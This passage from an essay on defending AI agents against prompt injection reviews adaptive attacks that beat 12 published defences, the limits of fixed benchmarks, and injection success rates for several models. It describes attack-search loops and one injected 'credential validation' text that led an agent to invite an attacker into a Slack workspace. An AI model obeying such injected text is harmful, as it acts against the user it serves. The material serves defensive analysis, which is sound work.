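In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. All 12 relied on the model or on filters around it. Some were defences against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful answers from the model.

Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attack, most of which followed the same loop. The attacker generates candidate texts, tries them against the defence, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write better ones. A program can do this by search or reinforcement learning. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

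Prompt sandwiching, one of these defences, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this and a similar defence, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack used text saying that the agent had to complete a "credential validation" before it could post to a Slack channel, with steps that included inviting the attacker to the workspace. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the harmful steps seemed to be part of carrying it out.

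A fixed benchmark measures how well a defence handles one set of attacks. The designers may have adjusted the defence until those attacks failed, and an attacker can write others. Noninterference is a claim about every possible text, so a benchmark can disprove it but not prove it.

Benchmarks can also credit a defence with stopping attacks that would have failed without it. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve. An agent that planned before reading any outside text would resist these attacks without labels, so only the other 47 combinations tested the labels. To get a useful test, Zhou and colleagues had to force their child agents to obey the attacker.

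That method suits a gate better than a search for persuasive wording, because the tester assumes that the attacker already controls the model and checks whether the gate still holds. But it does not test the people and labels around the gate. Narisetty and colleagues propose that attackers should also try to forge the source of a text, trick the user into approving an action, and look for implicit flows. Nasr and colleagues' results do not show that gates would fail such tests, because none of the 12 defences they tested was a gate of this kind.

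### Do better models make levels unnecessary?

If models learned to ignore every hostile instruction, giving up tasks to enforce integrity levels might seem needless. Recent models have become much harder to mislead. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, and VentureBeat gives earlier ones for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

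| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
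| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a single ranking. The same model can be very safe in one setting and weak in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but not when it operated programs through a graphical interface. For GPT-6 Sol, the indirect rate is the relevant one, because an attacker of the landlord assistant reaches the model only through an email.

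A 2.87% success rate is low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, though by less than if each attempt were independent. With independent attempts, a 2.87% rate would give an attacker an even chance of success after about 24 emails. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, whereas independent attempts at that rate would have been almost certain to succeed.

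These rates also depend on the attacker. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker announced in July 2026 that consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A stronger attacker could raise the rates for newer models too, but a more persuasive email would not change the result of a gate that checks only labels.

Even a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions could still accept a false invoice that contained no instructions. A better model might notice that the account number differs from last month's, but if this is the first invoice, the inbox may contain nothing to compare it with.

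Better models change which tasks justify a gate. For an agent that sorts bug reports, an occasional wrong tag is easy to correct, so a strong model may be good enough without one. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, so even a 0.41% attack success rate could be too high if strangers can keep emailing the assistant.
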